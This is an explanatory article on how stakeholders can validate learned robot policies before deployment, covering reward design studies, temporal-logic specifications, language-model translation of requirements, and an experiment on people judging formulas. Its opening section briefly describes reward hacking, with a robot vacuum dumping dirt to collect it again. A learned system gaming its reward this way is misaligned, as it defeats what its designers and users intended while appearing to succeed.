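# Can people check a learned robot policy before it is deployed? What validation by stakeholders requires

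## What does a stakeholder have to establish about a learned policy?

Validating a learned robot policy means confirming, before the robot goes into service, that it will behave as its stakeholders want. Stakeholders are the people with a legitimate say in how the robot behaves. A policy is the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. For example, a robot vacuum's policy may include reversing when it meets stairs and cleaning around heavy objects (Narayan, 2025, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*). Engineers used to write such rules by hand, from equations for the robot's joints and its contact with objects. In many recent systems, the policy is a neural network fitted to data, and nobody has written down what it will do in a given situation. Stakeholders can't read the policy to find that out, so they need another way to check it.

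### How a policy comes about

The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) defines a robot policy as a model that takes the current observation (camera images and joint readings), optionally with an instruction in words, and predicts a short sequence of actions. The robot carries out the actions, observes again, and repeats the cycle. One run of the policy from a given starting situation is called a rollout, and the sequence of states the robot passes through is called a trajectory.

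Engineers obtain the network mainly by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning a person steers the robot through the task many times, often by remote control, and training adjusts the network until its actions in the recorded situations resemble the person's. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, a description of an open-source library for robot learning, report that ACT, a small and popular policy, can perform well after as few as 50 recorded demonstrations. Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a reward, a number r for each step of a run. By trial and error, training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total,

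J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Narayan's vacuum earns a large reward for picking up dirt and pays a heavy penalty for falling down stairs. The trade-off can produce a cautious path near the staircase although nobody wrote a rule about cautious paths.

Both methods convey what the engineer wants only indirectly, and either can produce a policy that does something else. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) name overfitting as a typical fault of imitation learning, where the network reproduces its examples but does badly in other situations. For reinforcement learning, they point to reward hacking, where a policy gets a high reward through behaviour that nobody intended. For example, a robot vacuum rewarded for each gram of dirt it collects could score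 well by emptying its bin onto the floor and collecting the same dirt again.

Even a patient reviewer would struggle to check a policy by looking inside its network, partly because of its size. ACT has 52 million adjustable numbers, or weights, and π0, a larger policy in the same library, has 3.5 billion. A second reason, which Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, is that a network represents far more quantities than any one of its layers has numbers to hold them. Each number computed inside the network therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as the next movement of the gripper, is spread over several numbers. No single number stands for "the gripper is holding the bowl". Watching the robot from outside is limited too, because an observer who sees a gripper close short of a bowl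 cannot tell whether the network had the wrong position for the bowl or issued the closing command too early.

Researchers can now interpret parts of a learned policy. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the internal computation of a trained network, developed mainly through work on language and image models, and *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports relatively little such work on robots. Vision-language-action models turn images and a verbal instruction into movement. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that these models are harder to interpret because they output motor actions instead of the readable words that help researchers interpret a language model. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless split the internal activity of one such model, OpenVLA, into features, most of which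 are inactive at any moment. They named some of the features by a fixed rule, then forced single features on while the robot ran. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, the share of steps on which the robot moved in the named way rose from a quarter or less to above nine tenths. But a buyer wants to know what the robot will do in a building it has never entered, and a list of the features active at one step is not enough to predict that.

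### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation, and the usual reference is IEEE 1012, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Under its 2004 edition, *Software Verification and Validation* (IEEE, 2004), verification provides evidence that software conforms to its requirements, while validation provides evidence that it solves the right problem and satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. The current edition (IEEE, 2025), published in August 2025, also covers systems and hardware and keeps the distinction.

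Definitions of validation and verification are less distinct than textbooks suggest. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Validation* cites the 2004 edition for a definition that also counts checking a system against "specified requirements" as validation, which is very nearly verification. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *STL*, a study of people checking formal rules for robots, that some engineers dispute whether the two activities differ at all. They keep them separate and treat validation as the question of whether a product operates "in and only in the ways that I want it to". Much of the difficulty is in establishing that it operates only in those ways.

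Suppose the maker of a robot vacuum sets three requirements: cover 95 per cent of the open floor, never go over the edge of a stair, and return to the dock before the battery runs out. The vacuum meets all three in hundreds of test runs in furnished flats. Then one night an owner's dog has an accident on the carpet, and the vacuum spreads the mess through every room. The vacuum passed verification because it met the stated requirements, but it failed validation because the owner wanted clean floors and no requirement covered things it should not drive through. More tests against the same requirements would not have revealed the fault, because the vacuum would have passed them all. The maker can add a requirement about dog mess, but that would not cover the next thing an owner wants that the requirements leave out. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as saying that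 nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from errors in implementing them.

### Who has to be satisfied

"User needs" can mean the needs of several different groups. *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, lists users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Investigators and lawyers mostly get involved after something has gone wrong. Before deployment, the relevant stakeholders are the buyer, the operator, the domain expert, the regulator and the bystander, who know very different things.

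The buyer of a larger cleaning robot for a hospital works in procurement and can demand test records and write conditions into the contract, but has probably never cleaned a ward. The cleaner who will operate the robot knows which corner is always wet and when the meal trolleys come through. After a month she will also know how the robot usually behaves, but she doesn't know this on the day of acceptance. A nurse responsible for infection control, the domain expert here, sees at once that a route from an isolation room straight into a surgical ward is dangerous, while a robotics engineer might consider it efficient. A regulator can compare many products and in some fields compel companies to produce documents, but knows little about this hospital. A patient in the corridor with a drip stand knows only what the robot does within a few metres of him, yet he has the most to lose in a collision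 and never agreed to the robot's use.

The people who know most about what the robot should do therefore have little access to the policy, while the developer, who can run it a million times in simulation, may never have spoken to the nurse. The stakeholders also want different things. The buyer wants the corridor finished by six, but the patient wants the robot to go slowly. Calling a policy valid is of little use without specifying whose intent it satisfies.

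### From a few runs to every situation

A stakeholder has to establish that the policy will always behave acceptably under the conditions for which the robot is to be approved. Let O be the set of those conditions, each a combination of place, task, people and objects, and let A be the set of trajectories the stakeholder would accept. The policy is valid for that stakeholder if every rollout from every starting situation in O falls within A. One rollout outside A refutes this claim, while good rollouts prove it only if they include every possible rollout.

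Stakeholders can rarely check a policy in every situation it might face. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a hospital corridor, such as whether the door is open, the floor is wet or a trolley is parked on the left, give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Watching them all, at a minute each, would take a reviewer two years, day and night. A demonstration of fifty runs shows about one combination in 21,000. IEEE's 2004 text allows for this limit by treating a reasonable body of evidence as a trade-off between the time available and a finite set of conditions and assumptions.

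A small sample matters more because learned policies that behave well in one situation often can't be relied on in similar ones. Ahmed and colleagues write that vision-language-action models with very high scores on standard tests fail sharply when the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position changes, and that small movement errors can accumulate over a long task even under familiar conditions.

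Anyone who accepts a policy after fifty runs is thus making a prediction about the rest. In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) adapt research on situation awareness, an operator's grasp of a changing scene, to describe what such a person needs to know. They distinguish three levels: perceiving what a system did, comprehending why it did it, and predicting what it will do next or in other circumstances. Suppose the vacuum halts at the edge of a black rug. The owner perceives this by looking. She comprehends it once she learns that the downward-facing sensor gives the same reading for a very dark surface as for a drop. She has reached the third level when she can predict, before trying, that the vacuum will also stop at the dark bathroom tiles but will cross the beige carpet.

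Validation requires prediction, as Hurley and colleagues argue. A stakeholder has to establish how the policy will behave in situations nobody has seen yet, while a log of past runs, or an explanation of one halt at one rug, covers only situations that somebody has already seen. Comprehension often helps a great deal, but it may not be enough. An owner who knows how the sensor works may still be unable to predict what the vacuum will do when its battery is low and the black rug lies between it and its dock. The prediction need not be exact. The patient in the corridor needs to predict that the robot will stop for him, but not its wheel speeds, and the nurse needs to predict which doors it will not pass through.

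Experimenters can also score people's predictions to check objectively whether they understand a policy. Narayan taught participants the policies of two simple robots on a grid, then asked them to predict the robots' actions in layouts they had not seen. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, researchers showed 100 online participants replays of drives on public roads in Las Vegas, freezing the scene to ask them questions. Asking people whether they feel they understand is easier but much less informative. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people performed extremely poorly even when they reported greater understanding and trust.

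Mathematical proof can cover situations that nobody has watched. In model checking, as Manganaris and colleagues describe it, software explores every possible execution of a simplified model of the system and either confirms that all of them meet the specification or returns one that does not. Falsification is weaker because it only searches for a violation, and failing to find one does not guarantee that none exists. Both techniques require somebody to write A down first, but A is in people's heads, and they don't form some of it until they meet a case they dislike. A proof cannot supply a requirement that nobody has written down, such as the one about the dog.

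Written specifications for robots often use temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, single out two of its operators as especially useful:

- G, read "always", requires the condition after it to hold at every moment of the run. Under G(distance to people ≥ 2 m), one moment at 1.9 metres breaks the rule.
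- F, read "eventually", requires the condition after it to hold at one moment or more. Under F(docked), a robot that reaches its dock once has kept the rule, even if it rolls straight off again.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a version of temporal logic for measured quantities that adds time limits. G[0,30] means that a condition holds throughout the first 30 seconds, and F[0,600] means that it holds at some point in the first ten minutes. When operators are combined, their order matters. GF(docked) requires the vacuum to keep returning to its dock for as long as it runs. FG(docked) requires it to reach the dock at some point and stay there permanently, so a vacuum that never cleans can satisfy it. Experiments have found that people often misjudge specifications in this notation.

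### How to judge a method of validation

Validation ends in a decision to accept or reject a policy, whether the reviewer reads a specification, watches clips or studies test results. The share of bad policies caught and the share of good policies accepted should be reported separately, because accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, can mislead badly on its own. If 100 of 1,000 policies are unacceptable, a reviewer who accepts all 1,000 is right 90 per cent of the time but catches no bad policies. A second reviewer who catches 60 of the bad policies and accepts 810 of the 900 good ones is right only 87 per cent of the time, but fewer than 5 per cent of the policies she accepts are bad, compared with 10 per cent for the first reviewer. Safety depends mostly on catching bad policies, but a method that rejects nearly everything is useless to a hospital that needs its floors cleaned.

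To compute either figure, an experimenter must know which policies are bad, and this is seldom possible with real stakeholders. Hurley and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a simple intent, winning a small game on a grid, so that software could check each answer. They concede that wishes such as "watch out for nearby cyclists" are harder to define precisely, and reason that people who struggle to judge policies for the game will probably do worse when the policy involves cyclists. That seems plausible, though a reviewer may have years of road experience to draw on and lack similar experience with the game.

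A third measure is whether reviewers are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. A reviewer who is wrong but certain will sign the form, when doubt could have led them to ask for more tests or call in the nurse. Hurley and colleagues therefore asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer, and Sanneman and Shah treat well-calibrated trust as an aim of explanation in its own right.

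The last measure is how many hours of attention, how much expertise and how much robot time the check requires. Sanneman and Shah also include the reviewer's mental workload, which is easy to overlook in planning. Cadene and colleagues note that ACT needs retraining whenever the conditions of its task change. Each retraining produces a new policy, which has to be checked again.

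## How do stakeholders say what they want the robot to do?

Before reviewers can compare a policy with what a stakeholder wants, someone has to express that intent as numbers, recordings, formulas or sentences that a machine can use, and some of it can be lost in the process. The five common methods differ in how much the machine must infer and in what a reviewer can check afterwards.

| Route | What the stakeholder supplies | What the machine infers | What a reviewer can check |
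|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Points for good and bad events | The behaviour with the highest total | Whether that behaviour is the wanted one, mostly by training a policy and watching it |
| Demonstrations | Recorded runs | Which features of the runs matter | Whether the policy acts similarly in the recorded situations |
| Expert's formula | A wish, explained to the expert | Nothing about the intent | Whether a run satisfies the formula (by software), and whether the formula fits the wish (by a person) |
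| Structured English | A sentence in a fixed template | The formula, by fixed rules | The sentence, if the reviewer knows the template's keywords |
| Free English and a language model | An ordinary sentence | Operators, time limits, and the objects the words refer to | A translation back into English, example runs, or objects on a map |

### Rewards

Engineers rarely reward only the outcome they care about, because a robot that gets no reward until it succeeds by chance may never learn. They add smaller rewards for steps along the way, train a policy, watch it, and adjust the rewards until the behaviour looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that trial and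 error was also used in all eight self-driving publications whose authors described how they had arrived at their reward.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people write a reward function. The participants came from four US research universities, more than half were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to train a simulated agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants picked a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct reward was simply a point for every step without hunger and nothing otherwise. All the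 available algorithms could learn from that reward, yet 97 per cent of the participants added to it.

The researchers computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the real task. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53 per cent of the experts had written a reward that failed to encode the task. At least 11 rewards led to the right behaviour in the adjacent layout but not in the opposite one, so a stakeholder who watched those agents only in the adjacent layout would have had no reason to object.

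Most of the mistakes came from grading situations one at a time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Each number seems sensible by itself, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time, so the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 a step. About 83 per cent of participants reasoned this way, while only 30 per cent remarked that rewards accumulate.

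Many participants also fitted their reward to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One of them abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with a common algorithm for one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. A developer who keeps the reward but changes the learning algorithm may therefore get a very different policy.

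The 53 per cent figure comes from an hour's work on a toy grid, so it is not an estimate for robot companies, whose engineers have weeks and can consult colleagues. But the task was far simpler than cleaning a ward, and it had a known right answer to check against.

Reading the reward is a weak check if the experts who wrote it misjudged its effect. Outsiders often can't read it in full anyway. Of ten self-driving papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely, only one thoroughly described its reward and the settings that go with it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with the stakeholder's, but warns that it may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the stakeholder believes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward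 only as evidence of what the designer wants. Its method infers which objectives could have led the designer to write that reward for the situations he had in mind, and plans cautiously in new ones. Booth and colleagues point out that this view fits well with rewards that are right in the easy layout and wrong in the hard one.

### Demonstrations

A nurse who can't write a reward function can still demonstrate a task by steering the robot through the ward, but the recording will include things she happened to do as well as what she wants. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022) shows two recorded paths to a lamp. Both reach it within 15 seconds, but one cuts through walls and water, and a rule inferred only from arriving on time would accept both.

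Demonstrators seldom record failures, so the same system creates them by cutting recordings short. It counts every shortened recording as a failure because it assumes that people make no more effort than they need to. That works for fetching a cube, but if a cleaner went over a clean patch a second time out of habit, the system would wrongly count a recording that ended before the second pass as a failure. Prohibitions are even harder to infer from recordings. If the nurse stayed out of the isolation room in all fifty recordings, she may have been avoiding it or had no reason to go in. As Tumova and colleagues describe, some researchers learn a temporal-logic formula from the recordings instead of a policy, which at least gives a reviewer something to read.

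### Formulas and structured English

A temporal logic formula states the requirement explicitly, so the machine does not have to infer it. Software can decide whether any recorded run satisfies the formula and, for some systems, can construct a controller that always satisfies it. Meaning is lost earlier, when an expert translates the nurse's explanation of what she wants into a formula. Even people trained in temporal logic have misconceptions about it, which Greenman and Saarinen were the first to study.

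Structured English lets a non-expert fill in a sentence that software converts into a formula by fixed rules. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called FRETish, which has up to six fields: when the rule applies, what triggers it, which component it binds, the word "shall", the timing, and the required response. "Whenever a person is within one metre, the robot shall immediately stop" fills five of them. The conversion adds no errors, but the keywords have exact meanings that an ordinary reader may miss. "Whenever" requires a response at every moment the condition is true, while "upon" requires one only when it becomes true. If a patient stands beside the robot for a minute, the "upon" rule makes the robot stop when he arrives but lets it drive on while he is still there.

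### One request, two formulas

A nurse tells the robot, "Bring the tray, don't disturb anyone." Somebody, or some program, decides that disturbing people means coming closer than a metre and that ten minutes is soon enough. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest person, two formulas look like fair translations:

- Formula 1: F[0,600](tray delivered) ∧ G[0,600](d ≥ 1)
- Formula 2: (d ≥ 1) U[0,600] (tray delivered)

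The sign ∧ means "and". U, read "until", means that the condition on its left must hold until the condition on its right becomes true, which must happen within the time limit.

In one run, the robot keeps at least 1.2 metres from everyone until it puts the tray on a side table after four minutes. On its way out, it passes 40 centimetres from a sleeping neighbour. Formula 1 forbids this run because its distance rule covers the whole ten minutes. Formula 2 allows it because its distance rule ended with the delivery. Formula 2 is looser, since it allows every run that formula 1 allows, as well as runs like this one. A reviewer who sees only runs in which nobody is near the robot's path out can't tell which formula the policy follows.

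Neither formula captures the whole request. A robot that sounds a loud chime two metres from the bed at three in the morning satisfies both, and neither limits what the robot does after the tenth minute.

### English translated by a language model

A language model can translate an ordinary sentence into such a formula, so the hospital would not need the expert. Most evaluations of these translations use linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the same operators but works with true-or-false statements and a sequence of steps instead of distances and seconds. Evaluators count a translation as correct if it is equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that the two allow exactly the same runs, which software can check.

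Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, gave seven general-purpose models 447 English requirements, 306 from a collection of known trouble spots and 141 from textbooks. The prompts already named the basic true-or-false statements, so the models only had to combine them. Averaged over all models and prompts, about half of the answers were well-formed formulas and 24 per cent were equivalent to the intended one. The models did considerably better when the prompt asked for the formula as Python code. The strongest scored over 61 per cent, and the best single result in the paper's summary table was 72 per cent. Most of these models are now old. In a smaller test, the researchers gave 56 security requirements to Claude 4.5, a later model from Anthropic. With the basic statements supplied, it got between 37.5 and 59.4 per cent right, depending on the prompt.

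The most common serious fault was an operator that covered the wrong part of the sentence, which is also how the two tray formulas differ. By the paper's definitions, about 10 per cent of the answers were strictly looser than the intended formula and about 7 per cent strictly tighter. These figures show a tendency towards loose formulas, although Danso and colleagues interpret them as a tendency towards over-strict ones. The difference matters because a robot under a loose rule may do things the stakeholder meant to forbid, while a tight rule mostly slows it down.

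Newer models do better on a test that is harder in some respects. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas with software, turned them into English by fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the results. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68 per cent correctly back into formulas without examples in the prompt and 69 per cent with them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 63 and 67 per cent. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew. The largest have up to 80 operators and statements, far more than a request to a robot would normally need, so the scores may be too pessimistic for a request about a tray. But Claude Opus 4.7 also scored only 69 and 76 per cent on an older collection of 43 simpler formulas, for which earlier work had reported 95 to 100 per cent.

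Some of the apparent errors came from the benchmark's English paraphrases. After reviewers rewrote 29 per cent of the sentences, average accuracy rose by about ten percentage points. A fluent paraphrase can evidently lose part of a requirement before anyone tries to formalise it.

Results on engineers' own requirements are mixed. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one error, the formula required an output to be set as soon as a mode began, although the requirement allowed a delay. A specialised translator, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), produced well-formed formulas 94 per cent of the time but equivalent ones only 28 per cent of the time, which was still better than the general-purpose models it was compared with. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements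 into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) calls the accuracy of current models "already practically significant", but it also describes a formula that looked like a standard condition-and-response rule and meant something else.

These percentages come from different models, prompts and sentences, so averaging them would be meaningless, but they all show that correct syntax is a poor guide to correct meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found no study with a semantic error rate below 10 per cent on open-ended tasks. A malformed formula does little harm because the next program rejects it, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning is accepted, and the checker may then report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan.

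Equivalence also doesn't cover grounding, the link between words and the things they refer to. A robot can have the right formula for "go to the green room and then to the blue room" and still mistake another room for the green one. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) notes that two of the benchmarks in use leave out grounding.

### Asking the user to confirm

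With error rates like these, somebody has to confirm the translation before the robot relies on it. One way is to ask the user about whatever the sentence leaves open. DialogueSTL, built by Mohammadinejad and colleagues, asks whether tasks must happen in a given order, how long the robot has, and which object or place the user means. If it can't interpret a phrase, it asks the user to reword it. After one to three questions on average, it found the exact formula in 71 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. But the "user" in these tests was a program that had the true formula and always answered correctly, so the scores don't account for the mistakes people make.

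Even when a user answers the system's question correctly, the resulting rule can be wrong. For the instruction never to hit walls, DialogueSTL asked how many seconds the constraint should hold, and the simulated user answered 1,000. The resulting formula, G[0,1000](not at a wall), lets the robot hit a wall after about 17 minutes. A person who said "always" probably meant the rule to have no time limit, and might not realise that the question had added one.

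The opposite approach is to fix all the questions in advance in a catalogue. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model on the robot answers questions such as whether the robot must never go to a certain place, and if so, which one. The system then builds a formula from the answers. Four answers are enough for "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2". By design, the system never asks the user for clarification, so as it stands it confirms nothing with them, although a nurse would probably find a list of four answered questions easier to check than the formula.

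Bayat and colleagues translate the formula back into English, show it to the user, and build the controller only after the user agrees. They translate it with fixed grammatical rules, so the sentence follows the formula exactly. A language model adds an explanation, but the user agrees only to the rule-based sentence. For formula 2, that sentence would read roughly "the distance is at least one metre until the tray is delivered". A busy nurse could easily agree to that without thinking of the loophole.

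An example run would make the gap much easier to see. ARTEMIS, the system of Mendoza and colleagues, generates several candidate formulas and looks for short runs that satisfy some of them but not others, such as the one past the sleeping neighbour. The user accepts or rejects each run, and the system drops the candidates that don't fit the answer. Each answer removes about half of them, so sixteen candidates need about four answers, where an earlier method could need fifteen. On five sets of real requirements, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier systems. But the method depends on reliable answers, because one mistaken rejection can eliminate the right formula. It is also designed for experts in the field concerned, who may answer more reliably than a patient or a cleaner.

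The user also has to confirm the grounding, which means seeing which objects the robot has matched to the words in the instruction. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) presents LIMP, a system that translates an instruction into explicit task constraints and finds the objects and places it mentions in a three-dimensional map. The user can inspect this interpretation before the robot acts. In the tray example, a nurse could see that the robot has matched "the tray" to yesterday's tray in the sink, a mistake that reading the formula would not reveal. Quartey compares LIMP with other systems on understanding instructions, locating the right things and producing plans that succeed.

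The confirmation steps are plausible and the software scores well, but none of these results measures how often a lay user would notice a wrong translation.

### When stakeholders want different things

The tray request came from one person, but several people use a corridor. The operator of the cleaning robot wants it to pass people at a distance of 0.5 metres so that it finishes by six, while the patient with the drip stand wants it to stay 1.5 metres away. If the corridor is 2.4 metres wide, the patient takes up 0.5 metres against one wall and the robot is 0.6 metres wide, the gap between them is at most 1.3 metres. The robot can pass him if it keeps to the operator's distance, but it has to wait until he moves if it keeps to his.

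Formulas, rewards and demonstrations each settle this conflict differently, often without anyone noticing. If a formula requires both margins, the robot must keep the larger one, because staying 1.5 metres away also satisfies the half-metre requirement. Joining everybody's wishes with "and" therefore lets the most cautious person set the margin, and may leave the robot no permitted way to do its job. With a reward, the engineer who sets the penalty for closeness and the bonus for speed decides how much patient discomfort is acceptable to save a minute. A demonstration reflects the margin kept by whoever held the controls, who is rarely the patient.

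The engineer can end up making a decision that nobody assigned to her. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes the designer's role as ambiguous, because she may simply pass on how a task is done or may have the power to reorganise the activity. When she chooses how close a machine may come to a patient, she is clearly exercising power. Technical refinements don't remove the choice. Weighted STL, an extension that Tumova and colleagues mention, lets some parts of a formula count for more than others, but somebody still has to pick the weights.

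Someone responsible for the patients as well as the cleaning budget, such as the hospital's safety officer, could sensibly set the minimum margin, and the operator could choose any larger one. Patients should have a say through that person, since they can't negotiate with a robot and may have left by the next day. They shouldn't have the final word, though, because a robot that waits too readily may block the way for a bed. The hospital should also record who chose each number and who objected. If a nurse later sees the robot pass someone at 60 centimetres, she can find out whether the policy broke the rule or followed a rule she disagrees with.

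## Can people judge a robot's behaviour from its written rules?

Once a hospital's requirements for a robot are written as a formula, somebody has to judge whether the formula permits only behaviour that the hospital wants. Experiments with people give little support to the view that such formulas are readable enough for people to make this judgement. Many researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that describes systems in logic and proves things about them, hold this view.

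### Why a formula seems readable

Supporters of formulas argue that they are readable because, unlike in a neural network, every symbol and number has a defined meaning. A formula is also often short enough to print, and anyone who knows the notation can put it into words. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory describe this argument in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* and add that its supporters don't say how large or complex a formula can become before it stops being readable.

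If the claim is true, a reviewer should be able to use a formula to predict what the robot may do, whether software learned the formula from recordings or built a controller to satisfy it.

Siu and colleagues cite what they call a simple case of a formula that software learned from data. In words, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then the speed v_y must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, y must fall below 10.54 at some moment between 473 and 491. This translation is exact and in ordinary English, but a reader could recite it correctly and still not know whether the movement it describes is safe.

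### One formula, two paths

The following example is made up for illustration and comes from none of the studies. A robot on a grid moves one square per step or stays where it is. It must reach a goal within 30 steps and never come within one square of an opponent, counting diagonals. The opponent stands still. An engineer writes:

F[0,30](at goal) ∧ G[0,20](clear of opponent)

The robot starts in column 1, row 2, and the goal is in column 9 of the same row. The opponent stands in column 5, row 3. On one path, the robot moves down to row 1, follows it to column 9, moves up onto the goal at step 10 and stays there. It is always at least two squares from the opponent, so it satisfies both parts of the formula and wins.

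On another path, the robot waits at the start until step 22 and then heads straight along row 2. At step 25 it enters column 4, diagonally next to the opponent, and loses. Yet this path also satisfies the formula, because the robot stays clear for the first 20 steps, which is all the second part requires, and reaches the goal at step 30 by continuing along the row.

The winning path shows only that the formula permits a win. The formula is valid if every path that satisfies it wins, because the robot may take any of them. The losing path shows that the formula is not valid. To find that path, the reviewer has to consider everything the formula permits after step 20, not just what a sensible robot would do. Changing the 20 to 30 fixes the formula.

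A formula can also be invalid because it permits nothing. If the opponent stood next to the goal, the corrected formula would rule out every path, since the robot could not be at the goal while staying clear of the opponent.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to make this kind of judgement. They recruited participants from a pool of volunteers from the general public and by writing to formal-methods research groups they had no ties to. Participants earned $5 for finishing and about 67 cents for each right answer, and the top scorer earned another $25.

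The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue robots had to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding red players, who appeared in only some of the games and never moved. Participants saw a starting position and an STL specification, and had to decide whether blue would win with every plan that satisfied the specification. They chose among three answers:

- The specification is valid.
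- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because blue can satisfy it and still lose.

Participants first learned the rules of the game and the notation, then practised on sample questions with feedback after each one. Each participant then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case had one right answer, and participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

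The specifications came in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second was indented text, with English words in place of the symbols and each statement on its own line. The third was a decision tree, a chart in which the reader follows a branch depending on whether each statement is true. Some programs that learn formulas already produce trees. All the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. Siu told MIT News (2023) that none was longer than a paragraph of text, which is "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

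On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33 per cent. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent, more than the average participant, while approving every invalid specification.

The 45 per cent figure may slightly understate how well participants would have done if they had only needed to accept or reject each specification. Someone who recognised a bad specification but gave the wrong reason apparently got no credit, even though rejecting it would have kept a bad rule out of use.

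### A tendency to approve

Siu and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of a right answer. One clear influence was whether the specification was valid. Participants were mostly right about valid specifications and mostly wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. These differences were 0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations respectively, and anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

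These results imply that participants recognised fewer than about 40 per cent of the invalid specifications. The set held equal numbers of valid and invalid specifications, and participants judged more than half of the valid ones correctly but 45 per cent of the whole set.

Siu and colleagues use the term "affirmation bias" for this tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is. In a hospital, it would make people more likely to approve bad rules, which is more dangerous than rejecting good ones.

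Siu and colleagues suggest several causes. Psychologists have found that people take longer to process negative statements than positive ones and tend to avoid the extra effort. People also tend to prefer the status quo. Participants may also have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, an easy mistake to make in the two-path example. This last suggestion fits the results well, because the error rate was particularly high where blue could satisfy the specification and still lose, but it is still a conjecture. The bias may also depend on how the experimenter asks the question. In a 2024 follow-up with a different game and only two possible answers, Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of validity.

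Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. Participants rated their own familiarity, and the researchers lowered some ratings after reading participants' explanations. A few people had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. The effect was significant with both the original and the adjusted ratings. The correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, where 1 would mean that the more familiar participant always scored higher. Squaring 0.28 suggests that familiarity accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in participants' ranking. Education was also significant in the regression, but its simple correlation with the scores was not.

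The format made no significant difference, and neither did the participant's age or the complexity of the specification. The result for format is the most surprising, because a hospital given an unreadable formula would naturally ask for it in English. Participants tended to prefer the text version, and several said it helped to have the meaning of the symbols spelled out, but they did no better with it. This weakens the case for confirming a formula by reading it back to the user in words, as the system of Bayat and colleagues does.

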